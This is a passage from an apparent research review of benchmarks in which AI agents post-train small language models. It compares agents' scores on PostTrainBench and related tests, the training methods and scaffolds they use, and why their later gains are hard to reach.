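| PostTrainBench | Data, method, code, settings | Target model, test, prompts | 10 hours on one H100 per pair | Weighted average: 36.2 (July 2026) | Official instruct models: 51.1 | Pretraining; one model for many uses |
| PostTrainBench-Lite | As above | As above | 5 hours per pair | Mean gap closed, capped: 62.9 | Official instruct models: 100 | As above, plus writing, health and science |
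| Agent^2 RL-Bench | The training pipeline | Base model, grading | Fixed for each run | Task score: 93.28 on ALFWorld | Model before training | Pretraining |
| Curation-Bench | Training examples | Model, training recipe, tests | 10,000 examples, 10 attempts | Average of eight tests: 33.7 | Published methods: 33.2 and 33.3 | Training method, engineering |
| RSIBench-Data | Training data, a few settings | Model, SFT with LoRA, tests | 16 hours and $500 of training | Target score: better than first attempt in 14 of 24 cases | Base model | RL, engineering |
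| MLE-bench | The whole solution | Competition data and metric | Usually 24 hours | Competitions with a medal: 64.4% (February 2026) | Kaggle leaderboards | Collecting data; mostly also language models |
| RE-Bench | Code and experiments | Task and scoring | 2 to 32 hours | Agents scored 4 times as high as experts at 2 hours; experts scored twice as high as the best agent at 32 hours (2024) | 61 experts | Choosing the problem; large training runs |
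| NanoGPT speedrun | Training script | Target accuracy, hardware | Eight H100s | Share of the human speed-up reproduced (2025) | Next human record | Post-training |
| Anthropic's training-speed task | Training code | Small model, no GPU | One processor | Speed-up: 69.6 times (June 2026) | 4 times in 4 to 8 hours | Data, quality of the model |

Most of these tests concern a model's weights or the code that trains them. A better scaffold can also improve an AI system, and Gao and colleagues list two recent benchmarks for improving scaffolds. In HarnessDev, the agent builds a working scaffold from a minimal starting point and then keeps improving it with feedback from the tasks. Evo-Bench measures how well agents improve scaffolds for search, office work and general tasks, while controlling for the strength of the underlying model.

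## How well do agents do, and how do they spend their time?

In less than a year, agents on PostTrainBench have gone from barely improving their target models to closing two thirds of the gap to the official instruct models. Their working habits have changed less. Most agents use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) throughout, and many stop hours before the deadline.

### The scores

The table gives total scores under versions 1 and 1.1. Rank and colleagues published most of the version 1 scores in March 2026. Two later leaderboard entries, Claude Opus 4.7 and a variant of Opus 4.6 with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), come from *ANDES* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that writes training data. The version 1.1 scores come from *TrainExplorer*.

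| Version | Agent's model | Scaffold | Total | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 9.9 | 6% |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 17.1 | 22% |
| 1 | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Codex CLI | 19.7 | 28% |
| 1 | GPT-5.2 | Codex CLI | 21.4 | 32% |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.2 | 36% |
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 21.6 | 32% |
| 1 | GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 20.2 | 29% |
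| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6, longer context | Claude Code | 24.8 | 40% |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 28.6 | 48% |
| 1.1 | GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 19.0 | 26% |
| 1.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 22.0 | 33% |
| 1.1 | Grok 4.5 | Cursor | 23.5 | 37% |
| 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 27.2 | 45% |
| 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 28.6 | 48% |
| 1.1 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 31.7 | 55% |
| 1.1 | Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 32.0 | 56% |
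| 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 32.9 | 58% |
| 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 36.2 | 66% |

The benchmark changed between versions, so it is safest to compare agents only within one version. Of the three agents in both lists, Opus 4.7 stayed at 28.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.4 points and GPT-5.4 lost 1.2. The revision made little difference to these three, though it may have affected others more.

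Anthropic's best score nearly tripled between Sonnet 4.5 (released in September 2025) and Opus 4.7 (added to the leaderboard in April 2026). OpenAI's models meanwhile stayed around 20, and both GPT-5.3 Codex (17.8) and GPT-5.4 scored below the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI made its big gains later, with GPT-5.5 and then GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, finished about a point behind Opus 4.8 under version 1.1. Their predecessors, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, scored only 13.9 and 10.3 under version 1. Some of the improvement may come from the scaffold, because the older pair ran in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with models from many companies, while the newer pair ran in Claude Code.

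Claude Fable 5.1's score of 53.7 under version 1.2 is for Qwen3-4B alone, the target model with the highest base and official scores, so it can't be compared directly with the scores in either series.

### The methods agents choose

Rank and colleagues examined the agents' training scripts. Every agent used SFT as its main method. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning. When they did, they always used GRPO after a round of SFT, with a simple check of the final answer as the reward.

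Claude Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO most often, in 33% of its tasks. All of these were on AIME, GSM8K, GPQA or HumanEval, where a program can check the answers. Those four tests account for 16 of the 28 tasks, so Sonnet used GRPO on more than half of the tasks that suited it. Opus 4.6 used it in 3% of tasks. Sonnet scored 42.4% on HumanEval, the best result on that test of any agent in the March paper. But its total was only 16.4, well below Opus 4.6's, even though it used the more advanced method far more often.

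Agents also differed in how many weights they trained. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in almost every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used full fine-tuning in about two thirds of cases. More than half of Kimi K2.5's scripts used QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each.

Agents did most of their experimenting within SFT. A typical task folder contained train.py, train_v2.py and so on, sometimes up to train_v10.py. Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight versions per task, and sometimes more, mostly to change the data, the formatting or settings such as the learning rate. GPT-5.3 Codex usually wrote one or two.

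A larger study confirms this pattern. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs by 20 combinations of model and scaffold. They counted a training experiment only if a command began to update the target model's weights. A third of the runs contained no such experiment. The other 900 contained 5,111, an average of between five and six each.

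The first training method tried in a run depended mainly on the agent. In runs where Lim and colleagues could identify that method, Claude Code started with full fine-tuning 72% of the time, and Codex CLI started with LoRA or something similar 90% of the time. The same contrast appeared in all 28 pairs of target model and target benchmark. This suggests that the agents weren't fitting the method to the task, since their choices should then have converged on at least some of the pairs.

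Agents rarely changed their approach from one experiment to the next, a habit researchers call strategy lock-in. Lim and colleagues compared 3,557 pairs of consecutive experiments and found that only 74 (2.1%) introduced a new training algorithm, type of data source or sequence of training stages. They counted even a move from LoRA to full fine-tuning as a change. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because they could tell where the data came from in fewer than half of the experiments. *TrainExplorer* defines a switch differently and reports a rate of 9.5% for Claude Code.

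Rank and colleagues found a single use of DPO and no other preference training, but Lim and colleagues describe several newer runs that switched from SFT to DPO on ArenaHard-Writing, including three by Codex CLI. Two of these three gained less than a point on the agent's own small test, and the third got worse on its main measure. A Claude Code run that made the same switch roughly doubled Gemma-3-4B's win rate, from about 8% to 16.7%.

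### How agents use the ten hours

The Gemma run in the first section took 9 hours and 20 minutes, which is unusually long. Rank and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two to three hours. GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked for about four hours on average, and GPT-5.3 Codex worked for 53 minutes at its default setting. Many Qwen3 Max runs ended after 30 minutes to three hours without a usable model. Opus 4.5 checked the timer regularly and used much more of the available time.

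Within each scaffold, agents that worked longer tended to score higher. The extra hours may not be the cause, since a more capable model may also work longer because it finds more things worth trying.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tracked how an agent's activity changed over a long run. They gave GPT-5.4 a set of instructions and tools for post-training, also called AutoTrainess, and had a language model label the agent's activity in each two-hour block. In the first block, the agent tested the base model, looked for public data resembling the test, and matched its prompts and chat template to the test's format. In the second block, it wrote its own training examples more often (40 occurrences, up from 19) and began using DPO and similar methods. Towards the end, it spent more time studying the remaining errors and running the full test instead of a small sample.

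The agent usually built on its best model so far (322 times) rather than starting again from the base model (133 times). This makes sense under a deadline, because starting again means repeating all the earlier training, but it also makes the agent less likely to change its method.

The early, basic steps improved scores most often. Of the 26 rounds in which the agent brought in data similar to the test, 8 improved the score, as did 7 of the 31 rounds that changed the chat template. Preference training improved it in 1 of 35 rounds. A single round often included several changes, so these counts can't isolate the effect of each one, but they suggest that agents at their present level of skill lose little by neglecting preference training.

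### More reasoning, more time and a push to continue

Some models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. Rank and colleagues tried three levels with GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It scored 15.5 at low effort, 19.7 at medium and 17.2 at high, although high effort used almost twice as many tokens as medium and took about an hour and a half longer. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer reasoning filled the context window, so the scaffold had to compress the session more often and details got lost. GPT-5.3 Codex, however, improved from 13.8 at medium effort to 17.8 at high, using 2.8 times the tokens and nearly twice the time.

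Neither result is firm, because the difference between medium and high is close to the amount each model's total typically varied between repeated runs: 2.5 points against 2.5 for the first model, and 4.0 against 3.6 for the second. The explanation about lost details is consistent with the 1.6-point gain that Opus 4.6 made with a longer context window, but that gain is also within the usual variation.

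The time limit had a clearer effect. Agents given one hour reached totals of about 10 to 12, compared with 7.5 for the untouched base models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the full ten hours, while Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five. *TrainExplorer* describes a similar plateau in a Claude Code run on HumanEval, which reached its best score after 4.3 hours and then kept adjusting its SFT data mixture without further gain. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before using even ten hours.

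An obvious remedy for stopping early is to tell the agent to continue. In two PostTrainBench leaderboard entries, marked "Reprompted", a person did this each time the agent stopped before the deadline. The entries are for GPT-5.4, added on 10 April 2026, and GPT-5.5, added on 29 April.

The benefit of reprompting is hard to quantify because Zhao and colleagues give the reprompted GPT-5.5's results for one target model, Qwen3-1.7B, but not the same agent's results without reprompting. Its total there was 27.2, below the 30.2 of Opus 4.7, which was not reprompted. Some runs still ended badly despite the extra hours. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on BFCL, but it scored zero on AIME, the same as the base model on ArenaHard-Writing, and zero on HealthBench-Easy, where the base model scores 7.5.

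An experiment by Lim and colleagues suggests that the effect of a message sent partway through a run depends on its content. They restarted completed Opus 4.6 runs on GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME from a midway point and told the agent to switch to a specific other method. With the same time remaining, the agent beat the original run on all three tests, by 17.4 points on GSM8K. When they only asked it to reconsider its approach, it confirmed its existing plan every time and did no better.

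Lim and colleagues picked the restart points and alternative methods themselves and ran each test only once, so the 17.4 points show what was possible in that case, not what to expect on average. Still, a plain request to continue more closely resembles the message that had no effect. Such a request should help most when an agent has stopped with useful work left to do within its current method.

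### How much the scaffold matters

GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 7.7 in OpenCode, with the same tasks and time limit. In OpenCode, it failed to submit a model in some runs on at least four of the seven tests, so much of the difference probably comes from unfinished work. The table lists this and other comparisons of the same model running in different software.

| Agent's model | First setup | Second setup | Change | Measured by |
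|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | OpenCode: 7.7 | Codex CLI: 19.7 | +12.0 | Rank and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | OpenCode: 14.9 | Gemini CLI: 18.1 | +3.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenCode: 17.3 | Claude Code: 17.1 | −0.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI: 23.2 | Codex CLI with AutoTrainess: 26.9 | +3.7 | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenCode: 19.7 | OpenCode with AutoTrainess: 23.4 | +3.6 | Yu and colleagues |
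| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenCode: 12.1 | OpenCode with AutoTrainess: 19.6 | +7.5 | Yu and colleagues |
| GLM-4.7 | OpenCode: 7.5 | Custom scaffold: 21.6 | +14.1 | Zhao and colleagues |
| GLM-4.7 | Custom scaffold: 21.6 | Custom scaffold with ANDES: 33.4 | +11.8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code: 31.7 | Meta-Train: 32.9 | +1.2 | *TrainExplorer* |

The model matters at least as much. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 and Qwen3 Max only 7.4.

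**AutoTrainess** gives an agent the working routine of an experienced engineer. It consists of instructions and scripts in four modules, which the agent goes through again and again:

- *Planning and logging.* The agent reads its log of earlier attempts, names the main problem, and sets a goal for the next attempt with a criterion for success.
- *Data.* It chooses sources, builds a dataset and checks it for errors, duplicates and leaked test questions. Before settling on a format, it has to look at how the test presents its questions. If the data fail the check, it goes back a step.
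- *Training.* It must use one fixed software package, LlamaFactory, and do a small trial run before a large one. Reinforcement learning is allowed only if recent test results support it.
- *Evaluation.* It runs the real test, reads 15 randomly chosen answers, and decides whether the main fault lies in the data, the training or the prompt format.

GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI gained 3.7 points over the 23.2 it scored without help when Yu and colleagues ran it on an H20 GPU. The gain would look about twice as large against the official version 1.1 score of 19.0, but the official runs used a different GPU, the H100. The H20 is much slower, so computing speed probably did not limit GPT-5.4's score in the official runs.

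Yu and colleagues removed the modules one at a time to see which mattered, using only Qwen3-4B as the target model. The full system scored 32.6 and the unaided agent 26.7. The score fell to 29.1 without the data module, 24.1 without planning and logging, 24.0 without evaluation, and 20.2 without training. The last three scores are below the unaided agent's, so an incomplete routine may be worse than none. But each setting had only seven tasks, so some of this could be chance.

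The modules' effect on reliability is easier to interpret. With all the modules in place, 7.6% of the agent's evaluation commands failed. That rose to 22.8% without the evaluation module and 19.6% without the planning and logging module. Much of what goes wrong over ten hours seems to come from the agent losing track of which model to test or where the last fix was. Even with all the modules, only 7 of the 111 times the agent trained and then tested a model in these experiments produced an improvement that it kept.

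**ANDES** supplies data so that the agent doesn't have to search the web for it. The agent describes a skill that the target model needs, says how many examples it wants, and receives a finished dataset with a report on its quality.

The tool starts from a tree of 72 topics, divided into 394 themes and 1,182 scenarios. It draws scenarios at random, and a language model rates how well each one suits the requested skill. For GSM8K, a scenario about household budgets would presumably rate highly and one about poetry would not. A suitable scenario becomes the setting for a question that exercises the skill, while an unsuitable one yields a general question. The tool then draws more often from topics that have produced suitable scenarios, and it adds new themes and scenarios to topics it has used heavily.

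A language model then writes the answers, criticises them, discards those that need too much repair and rewrites the rest. The final check is for questions that look different but need the same reasoning. If many of these appear in the report, the agent can remove some and word its next request differently. On Qwen3-1.7B, this exchange of reports and revised requests raised the total from 26.8 to 30.4.

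With ANDES, GLM-4.7 scored 33.4, nearly five points above Opus 4.7, the strongest other agent in the comparison. But more than half of the improvement over OpenCode came from the custom scaffold that Zhao and colleagues built first. It has only basic tools for files and commands, a helper agent that monitors training, and a way to plug in extra skills. The scaffold alone raised the BFCL score from 1.5% to 59% but barely changed the HealthBench-Easy score. Adding ANDES raised the latter from 9.7 to 31.5. Suitable data for multi-turn medical conversations are probably harder to find on the web than examples of function calls.

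**Meta-Train** adds the least structure of the three. *TrainExplorer* adapted it from Meta-Harness, a method for improving scaffolds automatically. The agent proposes a training plan, carries it out, tests the result and stores everything. Before proposing another plan, it can look up the code, logs and scores of any earlier attempt to work out what went wrong.

With GLM-5.2, Meta-Train beat Claude Code by 1.2 points. A rise on BFCL from 48% to 71% accounts for 1.7 points, so scores on the other six tests fell slightly overall. The team built Meta-Train as a baseline for its own system, which scored 39.0 with the same model, so it had little reason to tune Meta-Train. Access to old logs may also add little for a model that already works well in Claude Code.

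All three systems also contain human expertise. People decided that the agent should first inspect the test format, run a small trial and check its data for repetition, whereas an unaided agent has to think of these steps itself. Gao and colleagues try to train that knowledge into the agent's model. Their RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of post-training tasks, records agents working on them, and uses the recordings as training data. The model should then need less guidance from its scaffold.

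A PostTrainBench score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, which matters most when the score is low. In March, GLM-4.7 scored 7.5 in OpenCode, which looked like evidence that it could not do post-training at all. By June, it had scored 21.6 with little more than a better set of basic tools.

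## Why are the first gains easy and the last ones hard?

An agent's first gains on PostTrainBench come largely from teaching the target model to answer in the format the test requires. Base models have more knowledge than their scores reflect, and a short round of SFT brings out much of it. Later gains require abilities the base model lacks. At that stage, limited computing power, the target model's size, the limits of SFT and the agents' tendency to stick with their first method may all hold the score down, and researchers have only partly separated these causes.

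### Learning to answer in the right form

The effect is clearest on GPQA, where random guessing gives 25% but the base models average 8.5% because they often give no readable answer. The base version of Gemma-3-4B scores 1.6%. An agent that taught its target models only to finish with a readable choice would gain 16.5 points on GPQA, even if the models guessed every answer. GPQA has a weight of 0.2246, so this would raise the total score by 3.7 points, from 7.5 to 11.2, which is about the level that agents with a one-hour limit reach.

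Later GPQA gains also look smaller when measured from the chance floor. GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.1% closes 78% of the gap between the base models and the official instruct models, but only 46% of the gap between guessing and the official models. In March, even Claude Opus 4.6's target models averaged 25.5%, barely above chance.

Rank and colleagues also tested the base models without further training, putting a few worked examples before each question (few-shot prompting) and leaving out the chat template. This raised the total from 7.5 to 18.1, about a quarter of the way to the official instruct models' score. The table breaks down that gain and compares it with the results of Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March paper.

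| Target benchmark | Base models, usual prompt | Base models, worked examples | Points added to the total | After training by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 3.2 | 25.5 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 2.3 | 41.0 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 2.0 | 24.7 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5 | 19.1 | 1.8 | 18.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
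| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 75.9 |
| Total | 7.5 | 18.1 | 10.6 | 23.2 |

The usual GSM8K prompt already contains ten examples, so most of the rise on that test probably comes from dropping the chat template. On HumanEval, the base version of Qwen3-4B improves from 36.6% to 67.7% when the prompt includes examples, while the official version scores 77.4%. The base model evidently had most of the ability to write these functions before any post-training.

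BFCL is the exception, because worked examples hardly help while training brings the score close to the maximum. The test requires little knowledge, so the gain from training still comes largely from learning the format, which is too rigid for a few examples to convey.

Opus 4.6's lead over the few-shot baseline, which adds worked examples to the prompt instead of training the model, comes entirely from BFCL. The other six tests contribute 17.5 points to Opus 4.6's total and 18.0 to the baseline's. With ten hours to train a model, none of the agents in the March paper beat the baseline on those six tests combined, although GPT-5.4 matched it.

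By July, though, the same six tests contributed between 29 and 31 points to the totals of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. Some of the increase may still come from knowledge the models being trained already had, but that the worked examples had failed to draw out. For instance, Gemma-3-4B scores only 0.5% on HumanEval with worked examples, but Sol and Opus 4.8 both trained it to about 50%.

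### The forecast and the scores since

In March, Rank and colleagues used this distinction to forecast agents' progress. They expected agents to raise scores from 7.5 to around 30 fairly easily, since a model could get there by following instructions and formatting its answers, which ordinary SFT teaches. They expected approaching 50 to be harder and probably to require distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning (RL) or new methods.

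Progress between generations of agents did not slow at a total score of 30. The best total rose from 9.9 to 23.2 in roughly six months, then gained another 13 points by July, when Sol reached 36.2. The November results cover only Qwen3-4B and use version 1.2, which leaves out BFCL. Kimi K3 had been level with Sol on that target model in the summer. Under version 1.2, Kimi K3 closes 51% of the gap to the official model, while Claude Fable 5.1 closes 83%.

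The forecast describes where the difficulty lies more accurately. Based on the scores and weights in *RSI-Prime*, Fable 5.1's total is 7.6 points below that of the official Qwen3-4B, and AIME alone accounts for 6.9 of those points. The scores don't show whether the newer agents got this far with the methods that the forecast named.

Returns diminish sharply within a single run. Lim and colleagues tracked the score against the number of tokens the agent used. On HumanEval, the first half of the tokens added 51.8 points and the second half added 9.8. On GSM8K, the last 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME, the agent solved one more problem after about 14 million extra tokens, which could easily be chance.

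### Abilities the base model lacks

AIME and ArenaHard-Writing lagged most in July, when Sol had closed 21% and 36% of their gaps, respectively. The two have since diverged, and on Qwen3-4B several agents now match or beat the official model's writing score, with the same target model and the same ten hours as in July. The lag in writing was therefore probably due more to the agents' choice of data and methods than to any limit of the target model.

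On AIME, the obstacle is more clearly a lack of ability. Lim and colleagues describe a run in which Opus 4.6 trained Qwen3-1.7B with SFT for four hours, until the model reliably wrote answers that the marking program could read, but none were correct. Opus then trained the model four more times with different synthetic problems, learning rates and training lengths, and the score stayed at zero.

Settings can still lower a model's AIME score. In another run, GLM-5.2 trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, which solved one and two of the 30 problems. The settings file limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which is too short for many competition problems. After GLM-5.2 removed the limit, both versions solved seven. A low AIME score therefore doesn't prove that the target model can't do the mathematics.

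### Computing power

Rank and colleagues estimate that official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours, at least a hundred times the ten an agent gets. The difference probably matters most for RL, because the model has to generate many answers during training. In one experiment by Lim and colleagues, 150 steps of GRPO took about three and a half hours on four GPUs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model, trained for 10,400 steps.

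For ordinary SFT, a shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation. GPT-5.4 scored no lower on the slower H20 GPU than on the H100. Lim and colleagues gave their agents four A800 GPUs for ten hours. Even with eight attempts at each problem, Opus 4.6's version of Qwen3-1.7B solved only one of 30 AIME problems, while the official version solved ten.

Agents also differ in how much they get out of extra time. Du, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Master*, ran several systems for twelve hours with Kimi K3 as the agent's model. They recorded how much the average score on PostTrainBench's tests rose between the sixth hour and the twelfth:

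| System | Gain from hour 6 to hour 12 |
|---|---|
| RSI-Master | 6.4 |
| Codex CLI | 4.4 |
| Kimi Agent Swarm | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 1.8 |

RSI-Master is the researchers' own system, in which a main agent assigns research directions to parallel workers and separate reviewers check the evidence. The same six hours produced a gain more than three times as large with RSI-Master as with Claude Code, so Claude Code was not making full use of its computing power. But none of these experiments came near the budget of an official pipeline, so they can't show how far an agent would get with a thousand GPU hours.

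### The size of the target model

Having 1.7 to 4 billion weights limits what a model can do, which helps explain why the official models reach only 51.1. Size cannot directly explain why agents fall short of the official models, because the models the agents train have the same number of weights. The AIME scores below compare the official models with the best result on each target model among the 13 agents listed in *TrainExplorer*.

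| Target model | Best agent on AIME 2025 | Official instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.9 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.1 | 10.0 |

Gemma and the larger Qwen model are about the same size, yet the official Qwen scores five times as high. The official Qwen3-1.7B also scores well above Gemma, with less than half as many weights. How the developer trained a model evidently matters more here than its size. The closest to a controlled comparison of size is between the two Qwen models. The best agent reached half the official score on the larger one and a quarter on the smaller one, so a small target model may also be harder to train.

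Du and colleagues tried their system on a much larger target model, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model it trained beat the official one on two programming tests, LiveCodeBench (41.2% to 37.4%) and SciCode (35.9% to 34.4%), but scored lower on AIME 2026 (73.3% to 83.3%). The gap had been wider with Qwen3-4B, where the same system reached 23.3% on AIME 2025, against 50.0% for the official model. A stronger base model apparently leaves the agent less to do, but the two target models also come from different generations and the two exams from different years.

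A small model can also be trained to beat the official score. Du and colleagues had the system train Qwen3-4B separately for 13 further tests in specialised fields such as law, medicine and physics, and the resulting models beat the official one on seven of them. On LEXam, a set of law exam questions, the trained model scored 32.2% and the official model 16.1%. The last points are hardest to gain on skills the model's developer had already worked on intensively, such as competition mathematics.

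### Distillation and reinforcement learning

SFT on public datasets can teach a model a format and some new material, but agents rarely go beyond SFT. Lim and colleagues took three runs in which Opus 4.6 had used only SFT to train Qwen3-1.7B, restarted them partway through, and told the agent to switch to RL.

- *GSM8K.* The agent switched to GRPO after its first SFT round, with the official training questions and a reward for the right number. The model reached 65.2%, against 47.8% in the original run.
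- *HumanEval.* The agent had the model write solutions to other programming exercises, trained it on those that passed their tests, and then ran GRPO with test results as the reward. The score was 62.8%, against 52.0%.
- *AIME 2025.* The agent ran GRPO on easier mathematics problems, where some attempts could succeed. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved two of the 30 problems instead of none.

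These results show that RL can rescue a stalled run within the time limit, but not that it beats well-executed SFT on these two tests, because the original runs were unusually weak. In all three, the agent had a journal for its experiments, a library of practical advice and a second agent that reviewed its models. Other runs with the same aids, in which the agent wasn't told to switch, averaged 77.3% on GSM8K and 62.8% on HumanEval. The switch brought a poor run up to the average on HumanEval, but fell short of the average on GSM8K.

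Starting with RL did not solve the problem on AIME. Lim and colleagues had a person review the agent's plan before training, and the reviewer asked the agent to spend most of its time on RL, with only a brief SFT warm-up. The agent found that the base model could already produce the required format, so it skipped the warm-up and went straight to GRPO. Its best score came within the first few training runs. Most later runs scored zero, and the agent kept adjusting settings instead of returning to its best model.

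The move from SFT to RL is also hard to plan, because an agent can't rely on the SFT score to choose its starting point. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* reports many cases where a model with a higher SFT score was no better after RL, and some where it was substantially worse. One reason is that SFT scores can be higher for models trained on simple or uniform data. Agents tend to build on whichever model has scored highest so far, as Yu and colleagues observed with GPT-5.4, but that model may be the wrong one to start RL from.

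Most of the evidence for distillation comes from outside PostTrainBench. Thinking Machines' student model reached 60% on AIME 2024 by imitation alone, but it trained on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, which an agent could hardly do in ten hours. In the Gemma run, two passes through about 200,000 programming examples would have taken almost 15 hours, and worked solutions to competition problems are usually much longer than those examples. A smaller, well-chosen set would fit in the time limit, but the agent would have to spend part of its ten hours on experiments to find one.

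### Strategy lock-in

Agents might get further within the same limits if they dropped methods that had stopped working. Lim and colleagues divide what a run fails to achieve into two parts:

total gap = (best score with any strategy − best score with the first strategy) + (best score with the first strategy − score achieved)

Only a change of strategy can shrink the first part, while better data formatting, debugging and settings can shrink the second. Agents changed strategy in just 2.1% of the steps from one experiment to the next. Of these 74 changes, 38 concerned the data source, 35 the training algorithm and one the sequence of training stages.

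Agents react to failure a little. Claude Code changed strategy in about 11% of steps on AIME and ArenaHard-Writing, where its first method worked badly, and never on BFCL, where its first method worked well. OpenCode almost never changed strategy on any benchmark.

Opus 4.6 kept to its current method even when a reviewing agent suggested alternatives. With the journal, the library and the reviewer available, it carried out all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions for improving that method and none of the 21 for changing strategy. In the HumanEval run, 11 of 14 reviews recommended RL, and the journal recorded that SFT had reached a plateau. The agent wrote scripts for GRPO, an RL method, but never ran them, and it trained 14 versions of the model with SFT.

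Lim and colleagues conclude that agents fail to reconsider a strategy once they have chosen it. Their description of this behaviour is convincing, but their figures suggest that it was not the main thing holding scores down. Over GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME together, the three aids raised the share of the gap closed from 48.6% to 75.1%, even though strategy changes remained rare. Better execution was therefore enough to close more than half of the gap that Opus 4.6 had left on its own. A poor choice of strategy may matter most on AIME, where the model still solved fewer than two of the 30 problems on average with the aids.

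### TrainExplorer: a test of lock-in

If staying locked into one strategy lowers agents' scores, a system that makes them change strategy should score higher with the same underlying model. *TrainExplorer* describes such a system, built on Claude Code and run with GLM-5.2. The system has two main parts, called strategy planning and execution decoupling.

At the start of each run, a planning agent plans once, using a library of more than 300 papers on datasets and training methods. The developers chose the papers by relevance, citations and where they were published. The planning agent reads an index of titles and short summaries, and opens the detailed entries only for papers that seem useful. It then lists candidates under headings such as data selection, data synthesis, SFT and RL, leaving out any that would not fit the target model or the time limit. The agent thus begins with several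 written alternatives to its usual method.

Three other agents then work in a loop:

1. The Idea agent picks any earlier experiment as a starting point and proposes one change, taken from the list of candidates or suggested by earlier results.
2. The Builder agent writes the code, and a separate process prepares the data, trains the model and tests it.
3. The Critic agent compares the new model with the one it started from, both in overall score and question by question, and records what the change seems to have done.

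Each experiment may change only one component, such as the data filtering or the training algorithm. To make this possible, the system stores data processing and training as separate pieces of code with fixed input and output formats. An ordinary agent often changes several things at once. In the developers' example, the agent adds worked reasoning to the training data and also begins packing several examples into each training sequence. If the score then falls, the agent can't tell which change to drop.

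TrainExplorer did change strategy much more often, switching its training objective or data source in 37.5% of steps between consecutive training runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. TrainExplorer scored 39.0 in total, and GLM-5.2 in plain Claude Code scored 31.7. Both had a ten-hour limit, which included TrainExplorer's planning time.

Strategy can't account for all of the 7.3-point difference. BFCL contributes 3.3 points of it. On BFCL, Claude Code averaged 94% with Qwen3-1.7B but 31% to 35% with the other three target models. We would expect the lower averages if one run in three succeeded and the other two received the base model's score, as failed or disqualified runs do. The remaining 4.0 points are spread fairly evenly over the other six tests, with 0.8 from AIME.

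The developers also removed each part of the system in turn, with Qwen3-1.7B as the only target model. It is convenient because BFCL scores barely differ between the versions.

| Setup with GLM-5.2 | AIME 2025 | ArenaHard-Writing | GSM8K | HumanEval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1 | 13.5 | 79.6 | 55.3 | 33.0 |
| TrainExplorer without planning | 1.1 | 23.8 | 73.9 | 57.3 | 32.5 |
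| TrainExplorer without single-component changes | 3.3 | 17.2 | 75.9 | 62.8 | 34.2 |
| TrainExplorer | 6.7 | 27.7 | 81.1 | 65.2 | 37.8 |

Without planning, the system did no better than Claude Code. Planning alone added only about a point, while planning combined with the one-change rule added almost five. This makes sense, because a list of alternatives is of limited use to an agent that can't tell which of its changes helped. But each total covers only seven tasks, and the difference on AIME between the best and worst versions is fewer than two problems.

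TrainExplorer also kept improving late in its runs. On AIME, its best score so far rose from 13.3% at five hours to 33.3% at ten, while Claude Code made no progress after the fifth hour. Luck probably contributed to the 33.3%, because when the final model from each run was tested three more times, the highest average for any target model was 26.7%.

The experiment shows that a system that changes strategy often can beat an ordinary agent with the same model, but not how much of the gain comes from changing strategy. The library also supplies good recipes, which would help an agent even if it picked one at the start and stayed with it. A cleaner test would give Claude Code the same library without making it change strategy more often.

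### Causes that remain entangled

*RSI-Prime* comes closest to isolating the agent's own judgement. It collected 350 complete post-training runs that had each closed more than half of the gap on their test, and used a language model to rate the individual decisions. It then trained GLM-5.3 on the runs, leaving out passages that contained poor decisions. The trained agent scored 48.2 on Qwen3-4B under version 1.2, up from 36.6 before training. The target model, scaffold, GPU and time limit were the same, so neither computing power nor the size of the target model can explain the 11.7-point gain. The gain is about a quarter of the gap between the base model and the official one. HealthBench contributed 5.3 of those points and AIME 3.0.

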